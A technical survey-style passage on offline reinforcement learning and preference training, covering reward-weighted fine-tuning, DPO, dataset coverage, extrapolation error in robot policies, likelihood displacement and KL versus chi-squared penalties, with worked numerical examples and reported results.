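Some of the improvement over the untrained model probably came from learning to state the answer in the required form. On ARC with written reasoning, the untrained model got 38% of answers correct and SWiFt got 80%, but GPT-4o's accuracy ratings were much closer, at 7.3 and 8.1 out of 10. On MMLU and CoSQL, the untrained model had a higher overall rating than either trained model, even though that rating was the reward used to train them.

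### Ordinary fine-tuning as reward weighting

The same inequality applies to supervised fine-tuning if a demonstrated response has a reward of 1 and every other response has a reward of 0. Qin and Springenberg (2025) use this in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* to explain that imitating carefully selected data often works well because it raises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. The bound again loosens as the model changes, so they add weights that tighten it. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the weight as the ratio of the current model's probability to the reference model's, clipped between 0.2 and 1.8.

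*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) introduced dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which weights each demonstrated token by the current model's probability of producing it. Ordinary fine-tuning can be rewritten as learning from the model's own samples, where a demonstrated token has an implicit reward of 1 divided by its probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 has a reward of 100, and one with a probability of 0.5 has a reward of 2, so unlikely tokens can dominate training. DFT multiplies by the probability to cancel this effect.

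*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* interprets DFT as a form of reward-weighted regression and proves that DFT's bound is tighter than that of ordinary fine-tuning whenever the model gives the demonstrations unequal probabilities. However, examples to which the model already assigns high probability get more weight, which makes them more likely and raises their weight again, until training depends on a shrinking part of the data. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the general point that weights that change with the model keep sharpening its distribution, whereas fixed weights lead to a fixed target.

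*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* counters the drift with a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. Llama-2-7B averaged 31.4% on three medical tests before fine-tuning. After training on 10,000 medical examples, it averaged 33.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, 29.2% with DFT and 42.0% with DFT plus the penalty. Adding the penalty to ordinary fine-tuning lowered its average to 31.0%. In mathematics, DFT alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 12.6% to 27.8%, and adding the penalty raised it only to 28.8%.

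These weights measure the probability the model assigns to a demonstration, not how good the demonstration is, so they give no way to prefer a better answer to a worse one. Rewriting the objective also doesn't make the data on-policy. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) notes that the text before each token still comes from the dataset, even when the formula averages over the model's own choices of the next token.

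### Comparing a response with others to the same prompt

When a dataset contains just one scored response per prompt, as many do, the exponential weight exp(r/β) cannot make one response to a prompt more likely than another. For a single prompt, the loss −w log π(y|x) is smallest when the recorded response has probability 1, whatever the positive weight w. The weight only determines how much the prompt counts relative to other prompts, and prompts with high rewards count most.

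For example, a dataset might contain an above-average response to a hard prompt, where responses average 6, and a below-average response to an easy prompt, where they average 9. With β = 1, the weights are as follows.

| Prompt | Average reward | Reward of recorded response | Share of weight, exp(r) | Share of weight, exp(r − average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 6 | 7 | 27% | 88% |
| Easy | 9 | 8 | 73% | 12% |

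Raw rewards give most of the weight to the worse response because it answers an easier prompt. Subtracting the prompt's average reward reverses this. It also removes any arbitrary constant that the reward model may add to all scores for a prompt.

Subtracting a baseline for each prompt changes the balance between prompts but not the relative weights of responses to the same prompt. A response with a reward of 7 still counts e² (about 7.4) times as much as one with a reward of 5. If a prompt has only one response, a positive weight still trains the model to imitate it, even if it is poor. The hope is that the model learns more from the good responses and applies this to similar prompts.

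SWiFt estimates the average by sampling extra responses, while AWR trains a value network. Du and colleagues instead divide exp(r/β) by an estimate of Z(x), the normaliser in the closed-form policy. They calculate it from all the responses in a training batch, scoring each as an answer to prompt x and multiplying by the reference model's probability of writing that response to x. This probability is almost zero for a response to a different prompt, so unless the batch contains several answers to x, the recorded response supplies nearly the whole estimate and its reward cancels out of the weight. Du and colleagues did train on preference data, which has two answers per prompt.

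Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, designed their method for single responses with a score, such as a user's thumbs up or down. They train a value V(x) alongside the policy, by minimising the square of

r(x, y) − V(x) − β ln(π(y|x)/ref(y|x)),

which is zero everywhere at the ideal policy. The ideal V(x) is β ln Z(x), which lies above the plain average. In the three-action example it is 1.03, compared with an average of 0.70. Richemond and colleagues stress that V(x) does more here than in on-policy learning. Subtracting a baseline from the rewards of the model's own samples reduces noise but leaves the average update unchanged. With recorded responses from another source, it changes the average update too, so a poor estimate of V(x) leads to a different policy.

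One can also apply a baseline to demonstrations that have no scores. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) lets the model attempt each problem twice and weights the recorded solution by 1 minus the model's success rate. Since the recorded solution has a reward of 1, this weight estimates its advantage. The model never trains on its own attempts. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 56.4% to 52.2%, while the weighted version raised it to 57.4%. Online reinforcement learning with eight attempts per problem reached 59.4%.

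### How DPO differs

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the same closed-form policy, π*(y|x) = ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). Weighted imitation uses known rewards to approximate this policy. DPO turns the formula round and asks which reward would make a given policy the best one. Taking logarithms gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x)/ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can calculate it directly. But the Bradley–Terry model of preferences uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both responses. If y₁ is the preferred response and y₂ the rejected one, the gap is

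g = β ln(π(y₁|x)/ref(y₁|x)) − β ln(π(y₂|x)/ref(y₂|x)),

and the predicted probability of the judge's choice is 1/(1 + exp(−g)). DPO trains the policy to make the recorded choices probable, by minimising ln(1 + exp(−g)). Because Z(x) cancels, it needs no per-prompt baseline.

Each training step raises log π(y₁|x) and lowers log π(y₂|x) with weights of equal size, β/(1 + exp(g)). At the start g is 0, so the weights are β/2 and −β/2. By the time g reaches 2, they have shrunk to about a quarter of their starting size. With two responses per prompt, SWiFt also uses equal and opposite weights, since standardising always gives 0.71 and −0.71, but these stay the same however far apart the two responses already are.

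Under imitation with positive weights, a poor response loses probability only because other responses gain it. DPO pushes the rejected response's probability down directly, and its loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. Suppose β is 0.1, and training cuts the preferred response's probability to 37% of its original value and the rejected response's to 0.7%. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51, even though both responses have become less likely. The loss doesn't determine which other responses gain the lost probability.

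### An early test on language models

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), Zhu, Sharma and colleagues compared AWR with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), then the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and with their own method, APA. APA aims at a policy of the same exponential form as AWR, but minimises the squared difference between log-probabilities instead of using weighted imitation. In most of the tests, the models wrote new responses during training and a reward model scored them.

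On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, APA earned the highest reward with models of 125 million, 1 billion and 6 billion parameters. PPO began to deteriorate on the two smaller models, while AWR remained stable. On questions from the StackExchange websites, however, AWR was unstable to some degree at every setting tried, and with the Dolly 7B model its reward dropped immediately. The plan was to run both AWR and APA at a temperature of 0.1, but AWR's loss exploded, so its temperature was raised to 1. AWR therefore had much gentler weights than APA in the main comparison.

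Zhu and colleagues say AWR is unstable because each round reweights the previous round's policy, so the changes multiply, whereas APA always measures changes from the initial model. This explanation doesn't apply to a fixed dataset, where the policy that produced the data stays the same.

They also ran a smaller offline test with the two smallest models and one random seed. A reward model scored all the recorded responses in the dialogue dataset, and the models, which had already had supervised fine-tuning, trained only on those responses. This time AWR did better than ILQL, a language-model version of implicit Q-learning, and APA did poorly, but none of the methods improved much on supervised fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues suspected that the recorded responses were too different from what the fine-tuned models would write.

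## Gaps in the data: what robots showed

Zhu and colleagues suspected a mismatch between the recorded responses and those the model would write itself. This is a problem of *coverage*, which is how well a dataset represents the situations a good policy would meet and the actions it would choose. Offline reinforcement learning defines coverage exactly, and robot experiments show several ways a policy can fail without it.

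### Measuring coverage

The *support* of the data policy is the set of all situations and actions that it produces with a probability above zero. An action outside the support never appears in the data, however large the dataset. An action inside the support may still be so rare that a few hundred examples don't include it. A density ratio captures both problems. Let d_π(s, a) be the share of its steps in which a target policy π is in situation s and takes action a, and d_μ(s, a) the same share for the data policy μ. Then

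C = the largest value of d_π(s, a) / d_μ(s, a) over all situations and actions.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) use this coefficient with the best policy as the target in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, though they note that any other target would do. The coefficient takes the following values for the data policy in the earlier example, which chose actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and never chose D.

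| Target policy | C |
|---|---|
| The data policy itself | 1 |
| Exponential weighting with β = 1 | 2.6 |
| Always C | 5 |
| Always D | infinite |

When C is 1, the target policy produced the data and plain imitation is enough. For larger values, Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse a cautious learner that ranks actions by a low estimate of their value. With N examples from a one-step problem with a single situation, the learner falls short of the best action by at most the order of √(C/N), so doubling C doubles the number of examples needed for the same guarantee. Earlier theory assumed a finite ratio for every policy. As *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, this requires a highly exploratory dataset, whereas the newer condition concerns only the best policy.

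If C is infinite for the best policy, the learner has no guarantee of coming close to that policy, but it can still improve on the data policy in some problems. In the example, the best policy always chooses D, so its C is infinite, yet exponential weighting raises the average reward from 0.70 to 1.35. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that no algorithm can guarantee to do better than the data policy when C is infinite for the best policy, which can't be true of every problem.

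In tasks with many steps, the ratio has two factors:

d_π(s, a) / d_μ(s, a) = [d_π(s) / d_μ(s)] × [π(a|s) / μ(a|s)].

The ratio compares how often a policy reaches a situation and takes a given action there with how often the recorded attempts do. It is the product of two factors. The first is large when the attempts rarely reach the situation, and the second when they reach it but rarely include the action. Suppose a robot turned right at a first junction in 10% of its recorded attempts, and turned right again at the next junction in half of those. For a policy that always turns right, the ratio is 10 at the first junction. At the second it is 20, the product of 10 for reaching the junction and 2 for turning right there, because actions that are rare early in a task make the situations that follow them rare too.

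Nobody can calculate C exactly from a dataset, because it depends on the unknown best policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists practical substitutes, including estimated density ratios and the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted examples that would carry as much information as the weighted ones). With continuous motor commands, a policy that always gives the same command has an infinite ratio even if the data contain hundreds of nearly identical commands. In practice, coverage depends on how close the recorded commands are to the policy's and how smoothly their results vary.

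### Searching for the best action

A method that trains a critic and then picks the action with the highest estimated value may pick one that is not in the dataset. Suppose 100 unrecorded actions are all worth 0, and the critic's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average about zero, but the highest of the 100 estimates will be around 2.5, and the method will pick the action with that estimate.

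The error then spreads to other estimates. For each recorded step, the critic learns to predict r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next situation and π(s′) is the action the new policy would take there. If the critic overrates that action, it will also overrate the step that led to it, and the step before that. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this *extrapolation error*. When the dataset is fixed, the robot can't run new trials to correct it.

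Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains a policy network to output the action that the critic rates highest. New DDPG learners trained only on data from other DDPG agents, in three versions of the experiment:

- The data were the million steps that another agent had taken during its training, with a lot of random noise in its actions to make them varied.
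- The learner trained alongside the agent that was collecting the data, and both used the same growing dataset.
- The data were a million steps from a fully trained agent.

In every version, the learner did much worse than the agent that had produced the data. The clearest evidence comes from the shared dataset, where the gap appeared in every trial. Both agents used the same algorithm and examples, but only the agent producing the data could test its own mistakes. When the data came from a trained agent, the learner soon chose actions that agent would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

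This can happen even with perfect data, as in a small example with two situations and two buttons, X and Y. Pressing X in the first situation earns 1 and leads to the second, where pressing Y earns nothing but leads back to the first. The dataset contains only these two steps, which together are the best policy. Fujimoto and colleagues apply an older method that estimates a button's value from recorded examples of the same button in similar situations. Since there is only one example of each button, the method gives each button the same value in both situations. With a discount factor of 0.9, these values are 5.26 for X and 4.74 for Y, so the policy always presses X, even in the second situation, where X earns nothing.

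The remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), limits the search to actions similar to those in the dataset. A generative model trained on the dataset proposes ten such actions, a second network adjusts each slightly, and the critic chooses among the results. BCQ matched or beat the data-collecting policy in every task, although plain imitation did best on the expert data. Larger adjustments worsened both performance and the value estimates. In another test, BCQ did much better than a demonstrator that acted at random 30% of the time and noisily the rest.

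The search is sometimes harmless. DDPG learned two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, from only 5,000 random steps, because random behaviour was enough to cover such small problems. The failure also occurs with discrete actions. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), several algorithms did worse than the policy that collected the data on Atari games, which have only a few possible actions.

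Weighted imitation trains the policy only on recorded actions, so it doesn't search for actions the critic rates highly. The critic may still overrate a recorded action, but the dataset contains at least some evidence about that action. Training the critic can also involve unrecorded actions, as it does in AWAC but not in implicit Q-learning.

### Averaging incompatible actions

Weighted imitation doesn't estimate the value of unrecorded actions, so it can't detect when the fitted policy chooses a bad one. Suppose an obstacle blocks every direction within 20° of straight ahead. In one recording the robot steers 30° to the left, in another it steers 30° to the right, and both earn the same reward. A policy that outputs a bell curve centres it on the weighted average of the recorded actions, here 0°, so its most likely action is to drive straight into the obstacle. Changing the temperature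 β doesn't help, because the two recordings have equal weights at every temperature.

If the right-hand route has a reward 1 unit higher, exponential weights with β = 1 give it 73% of the total weight and move the centre of the bell curve to about 14° right, where the obstacle still blocks the way. The centre reaches the edge of the obstacle only when β falls to about 0.62. Even then, the curve has a standard deviation of about 22°, so an action sampled from it would hit the obstacle 46% of the time.

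A robot in *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) had this problem when pushing a block past an obstacle. Half of its 100 demonstrations went left and half went right, but the policy trained by plain imitation pushed the block straight ahead.

Peters and Schaal's separate local controllers avoid invalid averages because the hand's acceleration depends linearly on the motor command when the arm's position and speed are fixed. If two motors contribute equally and the commands (6, 2) and (2, 6) both produce the desired acceleration, so does their average, (4, 4). At another position the motors contribute differently, so averaging commands from both positions may produce the wrong movement. Peters and Schaal therefore first learned to predict the acceleration from the command, found the regions where a linear prediction worked, and fitted their controllers there. But smaller regions would not help the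 robot at the obstacle, because both recordings start from the same situation and the average of the two safe routes is not safe.

A policy that can represent several separate actions avoids averaging them, but it can still fail. In *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained navigation policies on about 10,000 simulated routes around obstacles. A policy trained by plain imitation to predict a single action collided in 56% of tests with familiar numbers of obstacles and 80% of tests on new maps with other numbers. A diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random one and can represent several alternatives, collided in 55% and 81%. It also changed direction abruptly far more often. It probably failed because it started along one route and then switched to another, though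 the researchers did not establish the cause of each collision.

The paper's method calculates the available passages from the positions of nearby obstacles, learns which one to take, and gives the policy its previous choice as an input. It reached the goal in 96.5% of the familiar tests and 95.2% of the new ones. A single network that received the passages as extra information, but didn't have to choose one first, succeeded in only 25.8% of the familiar tests and 10.7% of the new ones.

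None of these navigation policies used reward weights. In *IDQL*, Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023) tested advantage-weighted regression (AWR) on a one-step problem with three separate clusters of actions. Its bell-curve policy did not match the target distribution at any temperature they tried. Applying the same weights to a diffusion model didn't improve performance on their robot benchmarks. They point to earlier findings that very flexible models can raise the probability of every training example, whatever its weight.

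They therefore trained the diffusion model by plain imitation. Each time the robot had to act, they sampled several actions from the model and used the critic to choose the best. On six mazes for a four-legged robot, this scored 474.6 in total, compared with 378.0 for implicit Q-learning with its usual AWR step. Part of the gain may come from choosing among samples rather than from avoiding averaged actions. Choosing among samples also brings back some of the risk of searching. With a simpler network, the diffusion model produced more actions unlike any in the data, and drawing more samples made the results worse.

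Averaging can also make a policy slow rather than unsafe. In a simulated maze called maze2d, an action is a velocity in two dimensions, and the best actions generally use full speed. The average of full speed east and full speed north points north-east at only 71% of full speed. A bell-curve policy trained by AWR on implicit Q-learning's estimates ended up with a standard deviation of 0.4, on a scale where full speed is 1. Dividing the velocities into bins, so that the policy could give each bin its own probability, moved its choices back to full speed. Training the policy to seek the critic's highest estimate, as DDPG does, gave the highest success rate and the shortest routes.

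The order reversed on some datasets that covered the possible actions sparsely. In a maze task with a four-legged robot and a running task with a half-cheetah, AWR did best and the DDPG-style search got no reward. On a different half-cheetah dataset with dense coverage, the search again did better. This is probably because dense data keep the critic accurate across the range of actions, while sparse data leave errors for the search to exploit. The recorded actions in the sparse datasets also clustered more tightly, so averaging them did less harm.

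### Drifting away from the recordings

A policy can imitate the recorded actions almost perfectly in every recorded situation and still fail on the robot. A small error puts the robot slightly off the recorded path, where the policy is less accurate, and the next error takes the robot further away. If a deviation of 0.1 millimetres grows by 10% at every step, it reaches about 1.4 metres after 100 steps.

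*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this kind of growth can be unavoidable. In some tasks, the policy's error when it runs is exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on the situations the expert encountered. This can happen even when the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out on their own, and the expert acts smoothly and without randomness. The result holds for any learner that outputs a smooth policy with either no randomness or the same noise everywhere. It covers offline reinforcement learning as well as plain imitation, so weighting the data by reward does not avoid the problem. But earlier work found that with discrete actions, the error grows at most polynomially.

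The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. The experts' recordings don't contain enough information to tell the systems apart. Each expert's corrections keep its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be stable in both but would not imitate either expert. With any smooth policy the learner chooses, small errors grow into large ones in at least one of the systems.

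In a situation with no recordings, the policy's behaviour depends entirely on how the network generalises from other situations. Weighting might make this worse. An attempt in which the robot slips and recovers may have a low return, and weights based on the return of the whole attempt would then give less weight to the steps that show how to recover. Advantage weights reduce this risk by comparing each action with others in the same situation.

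More varied recordings help most directly. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain imitation works well if the expert's recorded paths are spread out enough, even when the system would be unstable without the expert's corrections. If the recordings are narrow and the system is unstable, no offline method can avoid exponentially growing errors in the worst case.

For stable systems, a different kind of policy can also help. In a simulation of one of the difficult cases, a diffusion policy drifted less than plain imitation, and it did better still when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. This technique, called *action chunking*, gives the policy fewer chances to react to its own errors and amplify them. But doing nothing, or acting at random, eventually beat every learned policy, because the errors from these approaches were larger at first but did not build up. *Action Chunking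 and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking together with more exploratory demonstrations, on the grounds that changing the learning procedure alone cannot solve the problem.

### Weighting recordings of uneven quality

Recording new demonstrations takes robot time, so developers often pool old recordings from different robots and operators. The pooled data covers more situations and actions, but it also includes mistakes and movements that suit another robot's body. In *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) weight such recordings without using rewards.

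The method measures how clearly a recorded action explains what happened next. A scoring network receives the situation, a short sequence of recorded actions, and a pool of K camera images, and has to pick the image that followed those actions. The pool also contains images from other recordings. If the network gives the correct image probability p, the score is T = ln(pK). A score of 0 means the network did no better than chance. The weight is exp(T/β), the same form as in AWR, limited to the range 0.25 to 4.

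With 100 images and β = 1.5, a probability of 1% gives a weight of 1. A probability of 20% gives a score of 3.0 and a weight of 7.4, which the ceiling cuts to 4. The limits on the weights prevent any recording from counting more than 16 times as much as another, so the KL divergence between the weighted and original training data is at most ln 16, or 2.77 nats.

Average scores late in training were between about 2.8 and 3.8. With β near its initial value of 1.5, the average recording is above the ceiling, so the method probably works mostly by giving less weight to unclear ones.

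Zhang and colleagues compared this with equal weighting, starting from the same pretrained model. The table gives success rates in per cent. RoboCasa is a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, and the real-robot figures cover 12 tasks on three robots.

| Training and test | Equal weights | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, clean data | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| RoboCasa, clean data | 54.2 | 55.6 |
| Real robots, separate model for each data source | 60.8 | 67.1 |
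| Real robots, one model for all sources | 50.0 | 63.8 |

Reweighting made little difference on clean data. The researchers then damaged the training data by adding noise to some actions, cutting some recordings short and attaching wrong instructions to others. With all three kinds of damage together, the success rate on RoboCasa fell by 17.8 percentage points with equal weights and 9.8 points with reweighting. On LIBERO it fell by 12.9 and 6.8 points, respectively.

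Each real-robot figure comes from 240 trials, so the 6.3-point gap between separately trained models could be due to chance, but the 13.8-point gap between the pooled models probably isn't. Even with reweighting, pooling lowered real-robot success by 3.3 points compared with separate models. The extra coverage from other robots did not make up for the conflicts it introduced, although reweighting made those conflicts much less harmful.

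The limits on the weights were essential. Without them, success fell to 95.5% on LIBERO and 49.1% on RoboCasa, below equal weighting on both.

A bad action can get a high score. Knocking over a cup, for example, has an obvious result, so a recording of it could get a large weight. Zhang and colleagues expect poor demonstrations to be hesitant or ambiguous. That is plausible for teleoperated robots, but a score based on this assumption would miss a confident mistake.

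## Gaps in the data: what happens in language models

Robots trained on incomplete data averaged incompatible actions, drifted away from the recorded situations, and chose untested actions whose value a critic overestimated. Language models mostly avoid the averaging but can still drift. They can also exploit gaps in the data in a way the robots did not, because some preference losses place no limit on responses outside the dataset.

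### Two answers without an average

The robot at the obstacle steered straight ahead because its policy was a bell curve, which has a single peak. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary its own probability. If half of the recorded answers to a question begin with "left" and half with "right", imitation gives each word a probability of one half, and "straight" gets no extra probability from lying between them. Once the model has sampled "left", that word becomes part of the situation, and the model continues as the recorded answers beginning with "left" did.

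A language model can keep separate options distinct even for continuous quantities if it writes them as text. For example, a model that spells out a steering angle can put half its probability on −30 and half on 30, with almost none in between. The model may still contradict itself halfway through an answer, but that is a failure to follow its own earlier text.

### Errors that build on earlier text

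A language model generates each token from its own earlier output, so a wrong step in a calculation can put it in a situation that the dataset hardly covers. Suppose one token in 10,000 is an error from which the model never recovers. A 100-token answer then has a 1% chance of containing such an error, and a 10,000-token answer has a 63% chance. For 90% of 10,000-token answers to avoid one, the error rate would have to be about one in 95,000.

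The growth is still milder than in the worst robot cases, where tiny deviations grew exponentially. If every error spoils all the text after it, the number of spoiled tokens grows quadratically with length, so an answer ten times as long has about a hundred times as many. A model may also correct a mistake later in the answer. Experiments on preference training are little help in estimating the size of the effect in practice, because they score whole responses and don't separate drift from other causes.

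Reward weights change how much each recorded text counts, but the model still learns to continue recorded text. Song's survey describes a partial remedy. Several offline methods give less weight to responses that the current model is unlikely to write. This brings training closer to the text the model will have to continue, but reweighting cannot add examples of recovering from the model's own mistakes.

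### What a preference loss leaves open

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The dataset contains one comparison, between a preferred response and a rejected one. Nobody has scored the third response. Here are two policies that training might produce.

| | Grounded policy | Runaway policy |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 0.60 | 0.03 |
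| Rejected response | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Unscored response | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| DPO loss (β = 1) | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Weighted imitation loss | 0.79 | 3.78 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0.15 | 0.91 |

Both policies make the preferred response three times as likely as the rejected one. DPO's loss depends only on this ratio, so the loss is the same for both policies for any β. The KL divergence differs, but computing it requires the probability of the unscored response, which is not part of DPO's loss.

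Weighted imitation strongly favours the grounded policy. The table uses weights of 0.75 for the preferred response and 0.25 for the rejected one. Because both weights are positive, the loss becomes large if either response becomes unlikely. The loss is lowest when the policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.75, the rejected one 0.25, and any unrecorded response 0.

A negative weight has the opposite effect. Probabilities add up to 1, so whatever the rejected response loses goes to other responses. If training only pushed the rejected response down to zero, the other two would end up with 0.5 each, even though nobody knows whether the unscored one is good.

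DPO also raises the probability of the preferred response, which takes probability from all the others, so the net effect on unscored responses depends on the probabilities at the start of training. Suppose the reference model gave the preferred, rejected and unscored responses probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and training could adjust each response's logit separately. Raising the preferred response's logit by one and lowering the rejected response's by one would change the probabilities to about 0.34, 0.28 and 0.38. The unscored response gains because the rejected one started with such a high probability.

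If training adjusted the probability of each response separately, training on this one pair would always make the preferred response more likely, so it could never produce the runaway policy. A neural network adjusts the probabilities of many responses at once, which makes the runaway policy possible.

Positive weights are safer here, but they have two drawbacks. They leave the rejected response with a probability of 0.25, even if it is harmful, whereas DPO can push that probability close to zero. They also remove all probability from the unscored response, even if it is the best of the three. A network may raise the probability of good unrecorded responses because they resemble good recorded ones, but the weighted loss does not require this.

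### When the preferred response becomes less likely

By 2024, several groups had noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses it trains on. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

To rule out complicated causes, the researchers trained each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, using one-word answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more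 likely.

A language model scores each possible next token by turning the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and multiplying h by a similar list for that token. To widen the gap between two answers, training moves h in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list. This also changes every other token's score, depending on how well its list matches this direction.

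Suppose each word's list has only two numbers: (2, 0) for "No", (3, 1) for "Never" and (−2, 0) for "Yes". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives the direction (−1, −1). Moving h one unit in this direction changes the score of "No" by −2, of "Never" by −4 and of "Yes" by +2. If the three words start out equally likely, moving h half a unit gives "No" a probability of 11%, "Never" 4% and "Yes" 84%. DPO's loss at β = 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.31, so by that measure training has gone well.

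"No" loses probability because multiplying its list by the list for "Never" gives 6, while multiplying it by itself gives only 4. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal lists over all the tokens in each response and compute the same difference between the two products. They call this the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, and used it to identify the pairs that contributed most to displacement in two public datasets.

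The effect can undo safety training. When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard set of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this drop and worked better than adding a plain imitation term for the preferred responses, a common remedy at the time.

But a falling probability isn't always a bad sign. Song and colleagues simulated 100 possible responses, each described by 16 numbers, and gave the learner comparisons among only 50 of them, which did not include the best response. Both DPO and online training lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best one, because what the learner inferred about the 16 numbers also applied to responses outside the data. When they removed these shared features, DPO still moved probability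 to responses outside the data, but it had no information about which of them were good.

### How much coverage each method needs

The coverage theorems for preference training use the ratio π(y|x)/ref(y|x), because they assume that the recorded responses came from the reference model. Song and colleagues also assume that the learned reward is accurate on average for responses of that kind, with a mean squared error of ε. For DPO, the learned reward is the one that the policy implies. They measure success by reward minus β times the KL divergence, and prove that each method falls short of the best possible policy by at most the order of C√ε. The two methods differ in what C has to cover:

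- For DPO, C must bound the ratio for every policy that the model could represent.
- For online training with a reward model, C must bound the ratio only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β, where R is the largest score, positive or negative, that the reward model can give.

An example with three responses, one of which the reference model never produces, shows that DPO needs the stronger condition. A policy can match the true rewards of the other two almost perfectly and give the small remaining probability to the third. Its KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, and so is its shortfall. This proves that a disastrous policy can satisfy the assumptions, though not that training would find it.

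In practice, a language model gives every response some probability, so the ratio is never infinite, but it can be large enough to make DPO's guarantee useless. For example, if the reference model gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of one half, a policy that always writes that response has a ratio of about 10⁶⁰.

The online guarantee requires the reward model's scores to be bounded, which developers can ensure by clipping them. Without a bound, online training also fails in the same three-response example. Even with a bound, the guarantee may be weak. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the divergence limit is 20 nats, which would allow a policy to always give a response that the reference model writes once in 485 million attempts.

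Song and colleagues' own remedy, HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation), keeps DPO's loss for the recorded pairs and adds a KL penalty calculated on new responses from the model. Nobody has to judge these responses, so HyPO still learns from a fixed set of judgments, even though it uses new responses. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model was tested on summarising Reddit posts, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the divergence from 69 to 49 nats. It still did worse than online reinforcement learning with a reward model. Song and colleagues suggest that the reward model may generalise better, an effect their theory doesn't capture.

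### Why a KL penalty is not enough

If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under a KL penalty with weight β can make a response up to exp(R/β) times as likely as the reference model does. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that ratio is 22,026. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so it counts 22,026 as only 10. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this makes the penalty too weak to restrain a policy optimized for an inaccurate reward.

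They propose adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself. This lowers the maximum ratio to around 1 + R/β, or 11 in the same case. The chi-squared divergence also limits how much less accurate a reward model can be on a new policy's responses than on the reference model's.

The paper's main example has four possible responses, and this version uses 100 recorded pairs and β = 0.1. The reference model gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half of the time and a useless response, worth 0, 49% of the time. It gives each of two rare responses 0.5% of the time. One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0, but the learner isn't given this information. There is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the learner may then misidentify the better one.

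| Policy after a wrong guess | Safe response | Overrated response | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty, as in DPO | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| KL and chi-squared penalties | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

With a KL penalty alone, the policy ends up worse than the reference model. It also lowers the probability of both recorded responses. This is likelihood displacement again, caused here by a mistaken guess about responses outside the data. Raising β to 0.2 would increase the average reward to about 0.42, but Huang and colleagues construct a harder problem in which no value of β gives DPO a good result.

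Reward-weighted regression on the same recorded responses would give the safe response about 99% of the probability and earn nearly 0.5. It doesn't need a special penalty, because it never estimates the value of a response that isn't in the data. For the same reason, it would not find the response worth 1.

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, χPO (chi-squared preference optimisation), changes one line of DPO. It replaces ln(π/ref) with π/ref + ln(π/ref) and clips extreme values. This is enough to separate the two policies in the three-response example, where the loss before clipping is 0.10 for the grounded policy and 0.27 for the runaway one. The losses differ because the added term penalises making both recorded responses unlikely.

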